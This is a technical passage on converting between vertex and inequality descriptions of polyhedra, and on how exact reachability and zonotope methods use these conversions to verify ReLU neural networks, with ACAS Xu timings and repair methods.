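When we add the inequality z2 ≤ 1.2 to the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, the corner (0, 2) violates it and the other three satisfy it. Edges join (0, 2) to (2, 0) and (−2, 0). For (2, 0), s = 1.2 and t = 0.8, so the new point is (0.8, 1.2). The other edge gives (−0.8, 1.2). The diamond becomes a pentagon with five corners and five inequalities. The method skips the pair (0, 2) and (0, −2) because no edge joins them. The segment between them crosses the line z2 = 1.2 at (0, 1.2), which is redundant because it lies halfway between the two new corners.

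Skipping such pairs matters much more in higher dimensions. Cutting the 11-dimensional cube whose corners have coordinates ±1 by x1 + … + x11 ≤ 0 puts 1,024 corners on each side. This gives 1,048,576 pairs, of which only 2,772 are edges.

To find the edges, the method records which inequalities are tight at each vertex. Two vertices are adjacent exactly when the inequalities tight at both are not all tight at some third vertex. In the diamond, (2, 0) and (0, 2) are adjacent because z1 + z2 ≤ 2 is tight at both and at no other vertex. No inequality is tight at both (0, 2) and (0, −2), so any third vertex trivially meets the condition and the two are not adjacent.

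This test compares every pair with the whole list, which is slow, so implementations try quicker tests first. For example, in a full-dimensional polytope in d dimensions, two vertices that share fewer than d − 1 tight inequalities cannot be adjacent. Zaffanella reports that a quick test for confirming adjacency, added to the Parma Polyhedra Library (PPL), cut the time to compute the 65,536 vertices of a 16-dimensional cube from 7 seconds to 0.26.

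Adding one coordinate, ξ ≥ 0, extends the method to unbounded polyhedra. A point v becomes the ray (v, 1), a ray r becomes (r, 0), and the inequality a · x ≤ b becomes a · x − bξ ≤ 0. Every generator is now a ray of a cone, so the same update applies to all of them. The method can then start from the whole space, before adding any inequalities.

### From vertices to inequalities

The same algorithm computes inequalities from vertices with the two lists swapped. It adds points one at a time, sorts the inequalities by whether the new point satisfies them, and combines each adjacent pair of one satisfied and one violated inequality into a new inequality that is tight at that point.

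For example, add the point (0, 3) to the diamond. It violates z1 + z2 ≤ 2 by 1 and satisfies z1 − z2 ≤ 2 with 5 to spare. These two inequalities are adjacent, since their edges meet at (2, 0). Adding five times z1 + z2 ≤ 2 to z1 − z2 ≤ 2 gives 6z1 + 4z2 ≤ 12, or

3z1 + 2z2 ≤ 6,

which is the edge from (2, 0) to (0, 3). The left side works the same way, and the two violated inequalities drop out.

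Polarity turns the inequalities of a polytope into the points of its polar, so a library can use one procedure for both conversions. The library intersects two polyhedra by adding the inequalities of one to those of the other, and joins them by doing the same with their points. Wetzlinger and colleagues explain that CORA also uses polarity. It turns each inequality into a point, computes the convex hull of these points with Quickhull, and obtains the original polytope's vertices from the hull's facets.

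### Reverse search

David Avis and Komei Fukuda's 1992 reverse search algorithm finds the vertices without storing a list of them. It builds on the simplex method for linear programs, which moves along edges from vertex to vertex, improving the objective until no edge improves it. If a fixed rule chooses the edge, every vertex other than the optimum has exactly one successor, so the paths form a tree with the optimum at its root. Reverse search explores this tree from the root outwards. At each vertex it examines the neighbours, and moves to a neighbour only if the simplex rule would lead from that neighbour back to the current vertex.

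On the diamond with objective 2z1 + z2, the rule "move to the best neighbour" leads from both (0, 2) and (0, −2) to the optimum, (2, 0). From (−2, 0) the rule leads to (0, 2), where the objective is 2, rather than to (0, −2), where it is −2. The search goes from (2, 0) to (0, 2) and on to (−2, 0), then backtracks and visits (0, −2). From there it checks (−2, 0) again but does not list it twice, because the rule leads from (−2, 0) to (0, 2). The search does not need to store the corners it has visited, which also makes it easy to divide among many processors.

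The simplex method moves between bases, which are sets of d inequalities whose boundaries meet at a single vertex. In a simple polytope, such as a cube, every vertex lies on exactly d facets and has only one basis. The running time is then proportional to the number of vertices, up to a polynomial factor in the dimension and the number of inequalities. In other polytopes, a vertex can have many bases. Each vertex of the ten-dimensional cross-polytope lies on 512 facets, although ten are enough to determine it. Shifting every inequality by a tiny random amount makes a polytope simple, but can split one vertex into many. Bremner (1999), in *Incremental Convex Hull Algorithms Are Not Output Sensitive*, notes that such shifts do not produce a polynomial algorithm.

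### How long the lists can become

Peter McMullen's upper bound theorem limits the number of vertices that a conversion can produce. In an even dimension d, a polytope with h inequalities has at most

h / (h − d/2) · C(h − d/2, d/2)

vertices, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Some polytopes reach this limit, namely the polars of cyclic polytopes, which are convex hulls of points on the curve (t, t², …, t^d).

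With 20 inequalities in 10 dimensions, the maximum is 4,004 vertices, compared with 1,024 for the cube. With 40 inequalities in 20 dimensions, it is 40,060,020, compared with about a million for the cube. At eight bytes per coordinate, the longer list takes up 6.4 gigabytes, for a set that describes only 20 neurons. In a fixed dimension, the maximum grows like h raised to d/2 rounded down, and Kaibel and Pfetsch note that the running time of an algorithm by Bernard Chazelle grows at the same rate.

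The double description method can also run out of memory when the final list is short. For example, cutting the cube 0 ≤ xi ≤ 1 with the inequality x1 + … + xd ≤ 1.5 leaves only d² + 1 vertices: the origin, the d points with one coordinate at 1 and the rest at 0, and the d(d − 1) points with one coordinate at 1, another at 0.5 and the rest at 0. For d = 20, that is 401 vertices, but if the method adds the sum inequality last, it must first list all 1,048,576 corners of the cube. If it adds the sum inequality before the upper limits xi ≤ 1, no bounded polytope along the way has more than 401 vertices.

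Avis, Bremner and Seidel introduced "dwarfed" polytopes to expose this weakness. They argued that every main class of conversion algorithm has trouble with either vertices that lie on too many facets or large intermediate results.

Bremner used products of simpler polytopes to construct polytopes for which every order of adding the points is bad. The facet counts of two polytopes add in their product, but when one vertex of the product is still missing, the numbers of extra facets multiply. In dimension 32, the list of inequalities just before the last point is added grows at least as fast as s³, whatever the order, where s is the combined size of the vertex and facet lists. These polytopes are also hard for the other main types of algorithm, so running several algorithms in parallel does not help.

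### What is proved about the difficulty

Since the output can be exponentially long, no conversion algorithm can always finish in time polynomial in the length of the input alone. The usual standard is therefore time polynomial in the combined length of the input and output. Whether conversion meets this standard depends on the exact task. In the table, the input is a list of inequalities, and extreme rays are those that cannot be written as a combination of other rays.

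| Task | Status |
|---|---|
| List the vertices of a polyhedron that may be unbounded | NP-hard |
| List its vertices and extreme rays together | open |
| List the vertices of a polytope | open |
| List the vertices of a simple polytope, or of any polytope in a fixed dimension | polynomial |
| List the vertices of a polytope in a given open half-space | NP-hard |
| List the vertices of a polytope outside a given face | NP-hard |
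| List the vertices or facets of a projection of a polytope | NP-hard |

Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues (2008), in *Generating All Vertices of a Polyhedron Is Hard*, proved the result for unbounded polyhedra, using Farkas's lemma. They start with a directed graph that has a weight on each arc, and write the inequality xv − xu ≤ w for an arc of weight w from u to v. Adding these inequalities around a cycle cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≤ the total weight of the cycle, so every cycle of negative weight yields a contradiction. After scaling, the Farkas weights that prove a contradiction form the polyhedron

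{y ≥ 0 : Aᵀy = 0, b · y = −1},

and its vertices correspond one to one to the negative cycles. Deciding whether a list of negative cycles is incomplete is NP-complete. An algorithm that lists vertices in time polynomial in the input and output would decide it, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

This polyhedron is generally unbounded, and the argument fails for polytopes. An extra inequality far from the origin could make the polyhedron bounded, but every extreme ray would then produce a new vertex. The output might become exponentially longer, and an algorithm would be allowed correspondingly more time to write it. For the same reason, the theorem does not settle the complexity of listing vertices and rays together, as the double description method does.

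Papers on verification often say only that conversion is "NP-hard". For the bounded sets that verifiers usually handle, nobody has proved this or found a polynomial-time algorithm. *On Computing the Shadows and Slices of Polytopes* (2008) proves that the related problem of projection is hard, and Freund and Orlin's problem of deciding whether one polytope contains another is also hard. Wetzlinger and colleagues correctly call this containment problem "NP-hard", but CORA solves it by converting one of the two polytopes, so readers can easily confuse the difficulty of containment with that of conversion.

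The length of a list can also be hard to predict. *Approximate counting of vertices of 0/1 polytopes* (2026) proves that even estimating the number of vertices is, informally, NP-hard for polytopes whose vertices have only 0 and 1 as coordinates. Yet Khachiyan and colleagues report that algorithms can list the vertices of these same polytopes efficiently. A program may therefore produce the list at a steady pace but have no quick way to find out beforehand whether it will fit in memory.

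The open question makes little practical difference for many sets in ReLU verification. If we cut a box of inputs by the sign conditions of neurons with weights in general position, we get a simple polytope. Reverse search can list its vertices in time proportional to their number, up to a polynomial factor, but there are too many to list in practice.

### Checking that a vertex list is complete

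If a list of vertices is missing one, the set it describes shrinks and a verifier could accept a false property, whereas a missing inequality only enlarges the set. Given a missing vertex, it is easy to show that the list is incomplete, but it is unknown whether every complete list has a short proof of completeness.

Allamigeon and colleagues check that a list of vertices is complete by using the directions in which each vertex is optimal. The corner (2, 0) of the diamond maximises every linear function whose direction lies within 45 degrees of the positive z1 axis, and each of the other corners covers a quarter of the plane in the same way, so a list that omits a corner leaves a gap. In general, a list of points in a polytope contains all its vertices exactly when the corresponding cones of directions cover the whole space. Their program checks this mostly by comparing sets of indices instead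 of doing arithmetic. This is typically 1.5 to more than 5 times faster than computing the vertices with lrslib, a standard implementation of reverse search. They verified the program in the proof assistant Rocq, apart from the covering theorem and a result about edges, which they proved on paper.

*Novel upper bounds for Borsuk numbers from contact points and spherical partitions* (2026) uses a simpler check for more than 150,000 small polytopes. The fast program Qhull computes a candidate list of vertices, and a check in exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding errors, confirms that every edge from a listed vertex leads to another listed vertex. If the check fails, an exact double description program computes the vertices instead.

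### How program analysis handled these costs

The analysis that Cousot and Halbwachs introduced in 1978 computes, for each point in a program, a polyhedron that contains all the values the variables can have there. This can show, for instance, that an array index always stays within bounds or that a calculation never overflows. A test such as x ≤ y adds an inequality, and merging two branches requires a convex hull, so the same conflict arises as in a ReLU layer.

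The usual solution was to store both the constraint list and the generator list and update them with the double description method. In *Possibly Not Closed Convex Polyhedra and the Parma Polyhedra Library*, Bagnara and colleagues report that all the libraries they compared did this. In *Representation and Manipulation of Not Necessarily Closed Convex Polyhedra*, Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella (2004) point out that each operation can then use the list that suits it, and that inclusion tests benefit from having both.

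The disadvantage is that the library must also store the longer list. Older libraries required the user to fix the size of their matrices in advance, although the number of rows could grow exponentially. The program crashed if the size was too small and wasted memory if it was too large. The theorem prover STeP ran its polyhedra library as a separate process with limits on time and memory, and let the user stop it with a button. The PPL enlarged its matrices as needed and used integers of unlimited size to prevent overflow.

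Libraries represented strict inequalities such as x < 1 with an additional dimension, which could double the number of generators and leave many redundant entries in the lists. In one benchmark by Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella, removing these entries from the inputs beforehand cut the running time from 933 seconds to 5. Becchi and Zaffanella's PPLite does not use the additional dimension. APRON, another widely used library, gives analysers a common interface to several kinds of abstract set and includes the double description library New Polka.

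Libraries that store only inequalities avoid conversion, but they have to use Fourier–Motzkin elimination instead. Storing only inequalities is convenient for formal proof because Farkas weights can justify each result. The Verified Polyhedra Library computes its results with ordinary code, and Rocq checks the weights. Rocq-NN-Roll, a formally verified prover for neural networks, instead relies on a formal proof of Fourier–Motzkin elimination itself.

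### Independent blocks of variables

The largest gains came from keeping polyhedra small. If no inequality connects one group of variables with another, the polyhedron is the product of two smaller ones. Its vertex count is their vertex counts multiplied together, but a program can store the two vertex lists separately. For example, a 20-dimensional cube has 1,048,576 vertices, but a program that stores each variable separately needs only 40 endpoints.

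Halbwachs and colleagues tried this idea in 2003 and 2006. In *Fast polyhedra abstract domain*, Singh, Püschel and Vechev (2017) rebuilt the operations of polyhedral analysis around it. A statement that relates variables in different blocks merges those blocks. Joins can also create connections. For example, the hull of the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) satisfies x = y, although neither point connects x with y. On large benchmarks, including Linux device drivers of more than 50,000 lines, the method was between a hundred and a hundred thousand times faster than earlier libraries and lost no precision. Many analyses that had run out of memory or exceeded a four-hour limit with older code now took seconds. In *A Practical Construction for Decomposing Numerical Abstract Domains*, Singh, Püschel and Vechev (2018) found finer blocks and, on average, doubled the speed of the 2017 method.

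The method works because most statements in a program involve few variables, and many variables are unrelated. In one 417-line program that Zaffanella tested, 12,446 of 14,949 assignments changed a variable that the polyhedron did not constrain. Leaving such variables out of the polyhedron reduced the analysis time from 90 seconds to 43.

A dense affine layer removes this independence. The input square of the small network is a product of two intervals, so x1 and x2 form separate blocks. After the affine map, z1 and z2 limit each other, so the diamond is one block. In a layer that maps 784 pixels to 100 neurons, every neuron depends on every pixel, so changing one pixel generally changes all 100 values and the whole layer becomes a single block. The ReLU acts on each coordinate separately but does not remove the dependence between them. Convolutional layers have the same problem. Each neuron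 depends only on a small patch of the image, but neighbouring patches overlap and connect pixels across the whole image.

Exact conversion would have to handle hundreds of dimensions at once. Müller and colleagues instead select small groups of neurons and convert the description of each group's polyhedron approximately, using a partial double description method.

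## Exact propagation with vertices and face structure

Exact conversion is impractical in the 50 or 100 dimensions of a typical layer, but the set of values that layer can take may have far fewer dimensions. If a network has only five inputs, the values in every later layer form flat pieces with at most five dimensions, however many neurons the layer has. Exact propagation takes advantage of this by cutting the input set into pieces on which the network is affine and following each piece to the output. It never joins the pieces, so it adds no values that the network cannot produce. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that if the safe set is a polytope, it is enough to test the outputs at the corners of each piece.

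### The early method with inequalities

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, describe every piece by inequalities. Suppose that a polyhedron Ax ≤ b enters a layer with n neurons. The method goes through all 2^n sign patterns. For each one it adds n inequalities to the list, one for the sign of each neuron's input, and drops the pattern if no x satisfies them all. For the patterns that remain, it computes the image of the region under

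y = D(Wx + s),

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. (The final formulas in the paper leave out D, although the argument before them includes it. Without D, the inactive neurons would keep their negative values.)

Inequalities are convenient until that last step, which usually requires a projection if any neuron is inactive. Xiang and colleagues use a MATLAB library, the Multi-Parametric Toolbox, for this. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) attributes the method's slowness to repeated switching between inequalities and vertices.

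The example network in the 2017 paper has three inputs, two outputs, seven hidden layers of seven neurons, and random weights. The input set is a cube. The exact output set consists of 1,250 polyhedra and took 1,238 seconds to compute on a personal computer, or about one second per polyhedron. Using four cores in parallel reduced the time to 705 seconds.

Those 49 neurons have 2^49 sign patterns, about 563 trillion, so nearly all of them are empty. Geometry explains why. In d dimensions, n flat boundaries create at most

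C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions. Seven neurons and three inputs therefore give at most 64 regions in the first layer, out of 128 patterns, and the example had 20. With 50 neurons and five inputs, the limit is 2,369,936 regions, compared with 2^50 patterns, or about 10^15. A method that tries every pattern can't get through such a layer, even if only a few hundred patterns occur. Later methods take one neuron at a time and cut only the pieces that its boundary actually crosses.

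### Splitting a piece by its vertices

With vertices, the projection is no longer a problem, and the work shifts to the cut. For one neuron, the split runs as follows:

1. Map the vertices of the piece through the affine layer.
2. Look at the neuron's value at each vertex. If no two vertices have opposite signs, skip the cut.
3. Find the edges whose ends have opposite signs, and compute the point on each where the value is 0.
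4. Put the vertices with positive values in one piece and those with negative values in the other. Put the new points, and any old vertices with value 0, in both.
5. Set the neuron's coordinate to 0 on the inactive piece.

To try this on the small network, we add a second layer with one neuron, max(0, y1 + y2 − 1). The first layer cuts the input square along its diagonals into four triangles. On the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 1), both first-layer neurons are active, so the new neuron's input is 2x1 − 1, which equals −1, 1 and 1 at the three corners. The input is zero on two edges, at (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and the line between these points splits the triangle into a smaller triangle and a quadrilateral. The same neuron cuts two of the other triangles. It does not cut the last one, where y1 and y2 are both 0 and the neuron's input is −1 throughout. Seven of the eight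 possible activation patterns therefore occur, and each gives one affine piece of the network.

These corners are points in the input square, and it is useful to store them that way. A ReLU can flatten a piece in the layer's space, mapping several corners to the same point, but the corresponding input region keeps its shape. The network is affine on that region, so the next neuron's boundary still cuts it along a straight line. SyReNN takes this approach, storing each vertex as an input and evaluating the network there.

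Only the third step needs more than the list of vertices, because the new corners lie on edges, which the list does not include. Treating every pair of vertices on opposite sides as an edge would again produce mostly redundant points, and these would be paired up in turn at the next neuron. The vertex-based methods differ mainly in how they find the edges.

### Where the edges come from

In two dimensions, the order of a polygon's vertices is enough to determine its edges. SyReNN stores the vertices in counter-clockwise order, so each one shares an edge with the next. The tool goes around the polygon once to find the two places where the neuron's value changes sign, adds a vertex at each, and splits the list in two. It keeps a queue of polygons and cuts them until each lies on one side of every boundary in the layer, then moves to the next layer.

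No such order exists in higher dimensions. *Face Lattices* instead stores a polytope's face lattice, which lists the faces of every dimension and records which faces contain which. When a neuron's boundary crosses the polytope, it splits every face that has vertices on both sides. The intersection of that face with the boundary becomes a new face of one dimension less, so splitting an edge adds a point and splitting a polygon adds an edge. The complete lattice of each half can be computed from the old one without searching for edges or solving linear programs. However, the lattice can be large. A d-dimensional cube has 3^d faces, counting the cube itself, which is 243 in five dimensions and 59,049 in ten.

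Yang, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence*, store less by using a facet–vertex incidence matrix. It has a row for each facet and a column for each vertex, with a 1 where the facet contains the vertex. For a three-dimensional cube, it has six rows and eight columns, with four 1s in each row. The matrix determines all the other faces, including the edges. When a cut creates a new vertex on an edge, that vertex lies on the facets that both ends of the edge share and on the new facet along the cut, so its column is easy to fill in. For a ten-dimensional cube, the matrix has 20,480 entries.

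This is close to the update in the double description method, including its test for adjacent vertices, except that exact propagation must keep both halves of the polytope and never needs the coefficients of the inequalities. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) points out two further ways the method saves computation. An affine layer moves the vertices but leaves the matrix unchanged. The range of a neuron's input comes directly from its values at the vertices, whereas other exact methods usually solve linear programs to find it.

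Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, store no face structure and recompute the edges in every layer. They prove that two vertices share an edge exactly when their midpoint cannot be written as a weighted average of the vertices with either one of the two left out. On the diamond, the midpoint of (2, 0) and (−2, 0) is (0, 0), which is also the midpoint of the other two corners, so no edge joins (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which is not a weighted average of the corners if either of those two is left out, so they share an edge. Checking each pair requires solving a small optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable, which chooses the vertex to leave out. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners and 496 pairs, so finding its 80 edges takes 496 problems. The problems are independent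 and can run in parallel.

The edge test is correct, but the algorithm built on it isn't exact. It finds the edges once per layer, adds the points where they cross the boundaries of all the neurons, adds the origin if the set contains it, and then sorts the points by sign pattern. This misses any corner where two neurons' boundaries meet in the interior of a face. Take two inputs between −1 and 1 and three neurons with

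z1 = 2 + x1/2 + x2/2, z2 = x1, z3 = x2.

The boundaries of the second and third neurons meet at the input (0, 0), in the middle of the square, where no edge passes. The largest value of y1 − y2 − y3 among the points the algorithm computes is 1.5, but the input (0, 0) gives 2, so the algorithm would "prove" a false upper bound of 1.6. Cutting with one neuron at a time and updating the edges after each cut removes the error, because the first cut creates an edge from (0, −1) to (0, 1) and the second cut crosses it at (0, 0).

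### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Most of the timings for these methods come from ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle towards it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each and outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right turns.

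Researchers have proposed ten properties that these networks should satisfy. Property 1 requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay at or below 1500 if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* reports that when the benchmark appeared in 2017, running times ranged from seconds to days and some cases remained unsolved. The 2020 neural network verification competition included 186 ACAS Xu cases, and six tools submitted results for them.

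The ACAS Xu networks are far from trivial, with 300 ReLUs, but their input box has only 32 corners, which is about as favourable to vertex methods as a real application can be. Good results on ACAS Xu are therefore little evidence of how well these methods would work on image classifiers.

### Timings

Sotoudeh and Thakur used SyReNN to draw maps of the advice that one ACAS Xu network gives for every position of the other aircraft, with its heading and both speeds fixed. For slow aircraft meeting head-on, SyReNN found 33,200 affine pieces in 10.9 seconds and drew the exact boundaries between the different kinds of advice. They compared it with DeepPoly, an approximate method that keeps a few linear inequalities per neuron. On the whole region at once, DeepPoly could not determine the advice anywhere. It had to divide the region into a grid and analyse each cell separately:

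| Method, slow head-on slice | Time in seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SyReNN, 33,200 pieces | 10.9 | exact |
| DeepPoly, 25 × 25 grid | 9.1 | most of the interesting area undecided |
| DeepPoly, 55 × 55 grid | 43.2 | approximate |
| DeepPoly, 100 × 100 grid | 141.3 | approximate |

The other seven slices gave similar results, with 30,769 to 38,965 pieces in 10.2 to 13.0 seconds. The comparison favors SyReNN because drawing a map requires an answer at every point of a plane, whereas DeepPoly is mainly meant to prove that a classifier is robust to many small changes at once. A slice also fixes three of the five inputs, so even an exact map doesn't verify a property such as property 1.

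*Face Lattices* covers all five inputs. It reports much shorter times for its method than for Reluplex and Marabou, two solvers that search through activation patterns, and NNV, a tool based on star sets (which generate points from fixed vectors whose coefficients satisfy inequalities). The size of the difference is hard to establish because the 255 seconds it gives for property 2 evidently exclude the time spent on sets already computed for property 1, which has the same inputs. Its totals for NNV on properties 3 and 4 also disagree with the individual times in its appendix.

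Zago and colleagues tested property 1 with a limit of 24 hours per network. Their algorithm finished 43 of the 45 networks and reported that the property holds on all 43, but these answers are not proofs because of the missing corners. The 2017 method of Xiang and colleagues finished none. Two approximate methods, including AI2, finished all 45 but were too imprecise to prove the property on any of them.

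Reluplex also finished none in their tests, but this is probably because they ran competing methods as reimplementations in Julia. The original Reluplex results, which they quote, show 41 networks finished, and *Face Lattices* reports 28. The 2017 method's failure is more believable, since it has to go through 2^50 sign patterns for every piece in every layer.

Their most useful result comes from an approximate version they also built, which joins all the pieces after each layer into their convex hull. They expected it to be faster than the exact version, but it was slower because the hull had far more vertices than all the pieces together. The table shows the vertex counts for one ACAS Xu network, starting with the input box. Both versions miss some vertices, so the true counts may be higher.

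| Layer | Separate pieces | Vertices of all pieces | Vertices of the single hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 42 | 580 | 323 |
| 3 | 149 | 2,502 | 313,286 |

In the third layer, a separate piece had about 17 vertices on average. Testing every pair of vertices for an edge is quick for a list that short, but the single hull has about 49 billion pairs. Joining only some of the pieces gave totals between those for the separate pieces and the single hull. In the vertex description, taking the convex hull of a union only requires joining the vertex lists, but the hull can have many more dimensions than the pieces. Pieces with at most five dimensions, lying in different directions in a 50-dimensional space, can have a 50-dimensional hull, which the next layer then has to cut.

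### What limits exact propagation

The number of pieces is the most obvious limit, because each cut can double it. Practical counts stay far below this worst case. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite a result by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick that, for networks with random initial weights, the expected number grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. But the degree of the polynomial rises with the number of inputs, as it does in the formula for a single layer. A single layer of fifty neurons can cut a plane into at most 1,276 regions, but it can cut a five-dimensional space into more than two million.

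The number of inputs is a second limit, because each added input doubles the number of vertices of the input box. With 20 inputs, the box already has too many vertices for these methods before the first neuron cuts it, and images can be analyzed only on a line or plane through them. SyReNN handles lines through image networks well. It split 100 lines in 20.8 seconds for a small convolutional network, 183.3 seconds for a medium one and 615.5 seconds for a large one.

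Tracking the faces also adds a lot of overhead. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to extend SyReNN to more dimensions by cutting each facet recursively, but found the overhead of recording all the faces too large. They give no timings, so it is unclear at what dimension the approach stopped being practical. The work on face lattices shows that five dimensions are manageable. But a cube's face lattice triples in size with each added dimension, and an analysis may have to store tens of thousands of polytopes at once.

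Rounding is a smaller problem, but it affects soundness. SyReNN computes each new corner using floating-point division, so a corner can end up slightly inside the true set. The SyReNN paper suggests checking the results afterwards in exact arithmetic. Enlarging each polygon slightly to cover the error would not work, because the polygon would gain thickness in the other dimensions and SyReNN's two-dimensional algorithm could no longer cut it.

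### Repair and other uses

An exact analysis can trace an unsafe output back to the inputs that cause it, because each piece of the output set comes from a known region of inputs. This tracing isn't reliable with an approximate analysis, whose output set may include values that no input in the analyzed set produces.

Yang and colleagues use this in *Neural Network Repair* to retrain unsafe networks. They compute all the input regions that lead to unsafe outputs, add examples from these regions to the training data, and retrain. They repeat this until the analysis finds no unsafe region and the network still performs well enough. Ordinary adversarial training relies on the unsafe inputs an attack happens to find, and doesn't prove that none are left. The method repaired every network they tried, with negligible loss of performance, including networks for aircraft collision avoidance and for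 a rocket lander trained by trial and error in simulation.

Repair requires a new analysis after every round of training, so they also made the analysis faster. Most pieces are safe, so following them exactly to the output is unnecessary. The new version first computes an approximate set that contains every output a piece can lead to. If that set avoids the unsafe region, the piece needs no further cuts. The search follows one piece to the end before starting the next, so it doesn't have to store them all at once. The new version was five times as fast as purely exact analysis and used half the memory.

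Sotoudeh and Thakur change the weights directly. For a suitable network architecture, correcting the behaviour on a whole polygon of inputs is equivalent to correcting it at the corners of the affine pieces, so only finitely many points need to be corrected. They patched an ACAS Xu network to remove pockets of strong turns in areas of weak turns, to remove a band of "weak left" advice behind the aircraft, and to make the advice symmetrical. Finding the pieces took about 10 seconds for each of the three patches.

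SyReNN is also useful outside verification. Integrated gradients, a method for explaining a classifier's decision, measures the importance of each pixel by adding up the network's gradient along a line from a baseline image to the input image. Programs used to estimate this integral from sample points, with no way to determine the error. Because the gradient is constant on each affine piece, SyReNN can compute the integral exactly as a finite sum. Comparing the exact values with the sampled estimates showed that the usual sampling was too inaccurate, and the official implementation was changed to use a better rule for estimating the integral.

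Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, compute the exact set without listing its pieces. They study systems in which a ReLU network controls a machine, so the set of possible states passes through the network again at every time step. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope whose coefficients must satisfy linear equations, with some coefficients restricted to −1 or 1. With k of these two-valued coefficients, one hybrid zonotope can represent up to 2^k convex pieces. Each time step turns one hybrid zonotope into another, however many pieces it contains. Checking whether the set touches an unsafe region still requires a search over the two-valued coefficients, and therefore over the pieces, so a single linear program is not enough.

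## Zonotopes: short generator lists for sets with very many vertices

Exact propagation breaks down at about 20 inputs because the input box already has too many corners to list. A zonotope describes the same box with one vector per input. In d dimensions it has a centre c and vectors g1, …, gq, and contains all points

c + β1g1 + … + βqgq, with −1 ≤ βi ≤ 1 for every i.

The coefficients β1, …, βq range over a q-dimensional cube, so a zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map. The box of 784-pixel images, for example, needs only 784 vectors, each of length ε along one axis.

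### How much shorter the list is

To reach the point of a zonotope that lies farthest in a direction a, set βi to 1 if a · gi is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Each vertex therefore corresponds to one pattern of signs that a · g1, …, a · gq can take. These are also the activation patterns of a ReLU layer with weight vectors g1, …, gq and no biases. McMullen (1971), in *On zonotopes*, used this connection between zonotopes and arrangements of hyperplanes to prove new results about arrangements. If the vectors are in general position and q ≥ d, the number of vertices is

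2 · (C(q − 1, 0) + C(q − 1, 1) + … + C(q − 1, d − 1)).

Each facet has a normal vector orthogonal to d − 1 of the vectors. Every choice of d − 1 vectors gives two opposite facets, for a total of 2 · C(q, d − 1). Kulmburg and Althoff note in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* that no zonotope with q vectors has more facets.

A zonotope with 20 generators in ten dimensions takes 210 numbers to store, 200 for the generators and ten for the centre. If the generators are in general position, the zonotope has 524,288 vertices and 335,920 facets. Listing the vertices would take more than five million numbers.

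Only some polytopes are zonotopes. Reversing the signs of all coefficients reflects a point through the centre, so every zonotope is centrally symmetric, and so is each of its faces. The octahedron is centrally symmetric, but its faces are triangles, so it is not a zonotope. Nor is the cross-polytope in any dimension above two. If a property limits the total change over all pixels, the allowed inputs form a cross-polytope, so a verifier based on zonotopes must start from a larger set.

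### Operations that stay exact

An affine layer z = Wx + s sends c + β1g1 + … + βqgq to

(Wc + s) + β1(Wg1) + … + βq(Wgq).

For any matrix W, the image is a zonotope with centre Wc + s and vectors Wg1, …, Wgq. Computing it takes time proportional to rdq for r neurons. In the small network, the input square has centre (0, 0) and vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The layer maps these vectors to (1, 1) and (1, −1), the two vectors of the diamond.

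For a Minkowski sum, add the centres and join the lists of vectors. The result has only q1 + q2 vectors.

The support function also has a simple formula. Each term βi(a · gi) is at most |a · gi|, and all terms can reach their maximum at once because the coefficients are independent. The largest value of a · x on the zonotope is therefore

a · c + |a · g1| + … + |a · gq|.

This takes time proportional to dq and doesn't require solving a linear program. On the diamond, the bound on z1 + z2 is |1 + 1| + |1 − 1| = 2, which is exact.

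### Cuts and joins

The ReLU ends this convenience. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Set Convergence for Piecewise Affine Systems*, point out that the part of a zonotope on one side of a flat boundary is generally not a zonotope. Cutting the diamond at z1 = 0, for instance, leaves two triangles, which have no centre of symmetry. (Constrained zonotopes avoid the problem by adding linear conditions on the coefficients.)

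Zonotopes are not closed under joins, for the same reason. The graph of an unstable ReLU consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to the origin and one from the origin to (u, u). Each segment is a zonotope, but their convex hull is a triangle, which is not. There is no single best zonotope to replace the triangle, because many parallelograms enclose it and none lies inside all the others.

AI2, the 2018 verifier by Gehr and colleagues, split zonotopes at each neuron and joined the results, so it repeatedly had to enclose sets in larger zonotopes. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues found this join slow and imprecise. Their 2018 verifier, DeepZ, does not split or join zonotopes.

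### The DeepZ relaxation

DeepZ encloses the graph of each unstable ReLU in a parallelogram. Two sides are vertical, at z = l and z = u, and the other two have a slope λ between 0 and 1. The lower of these sides is y = λz, which touches the graph at the origin. The upper side must pass above both ends of the graph. At (l, 0) the graph is −λl above the lower side, and at (u, u) it is (1 − λ)u above it, so the parallelogram's vertical height must be the larger of these two numbers. As λ grows, the first number increases and the second decreases. The height is smallest when they are equal, which gives

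λ = u / (u − l).

The width is fixed, so this slope also gives the smallest area. Half the height is

μ = −ul / (2(u − l)),

and the relaxation becomes

y = λz + μ + μβnew, with −1 ≤ βnew ≤ 1.

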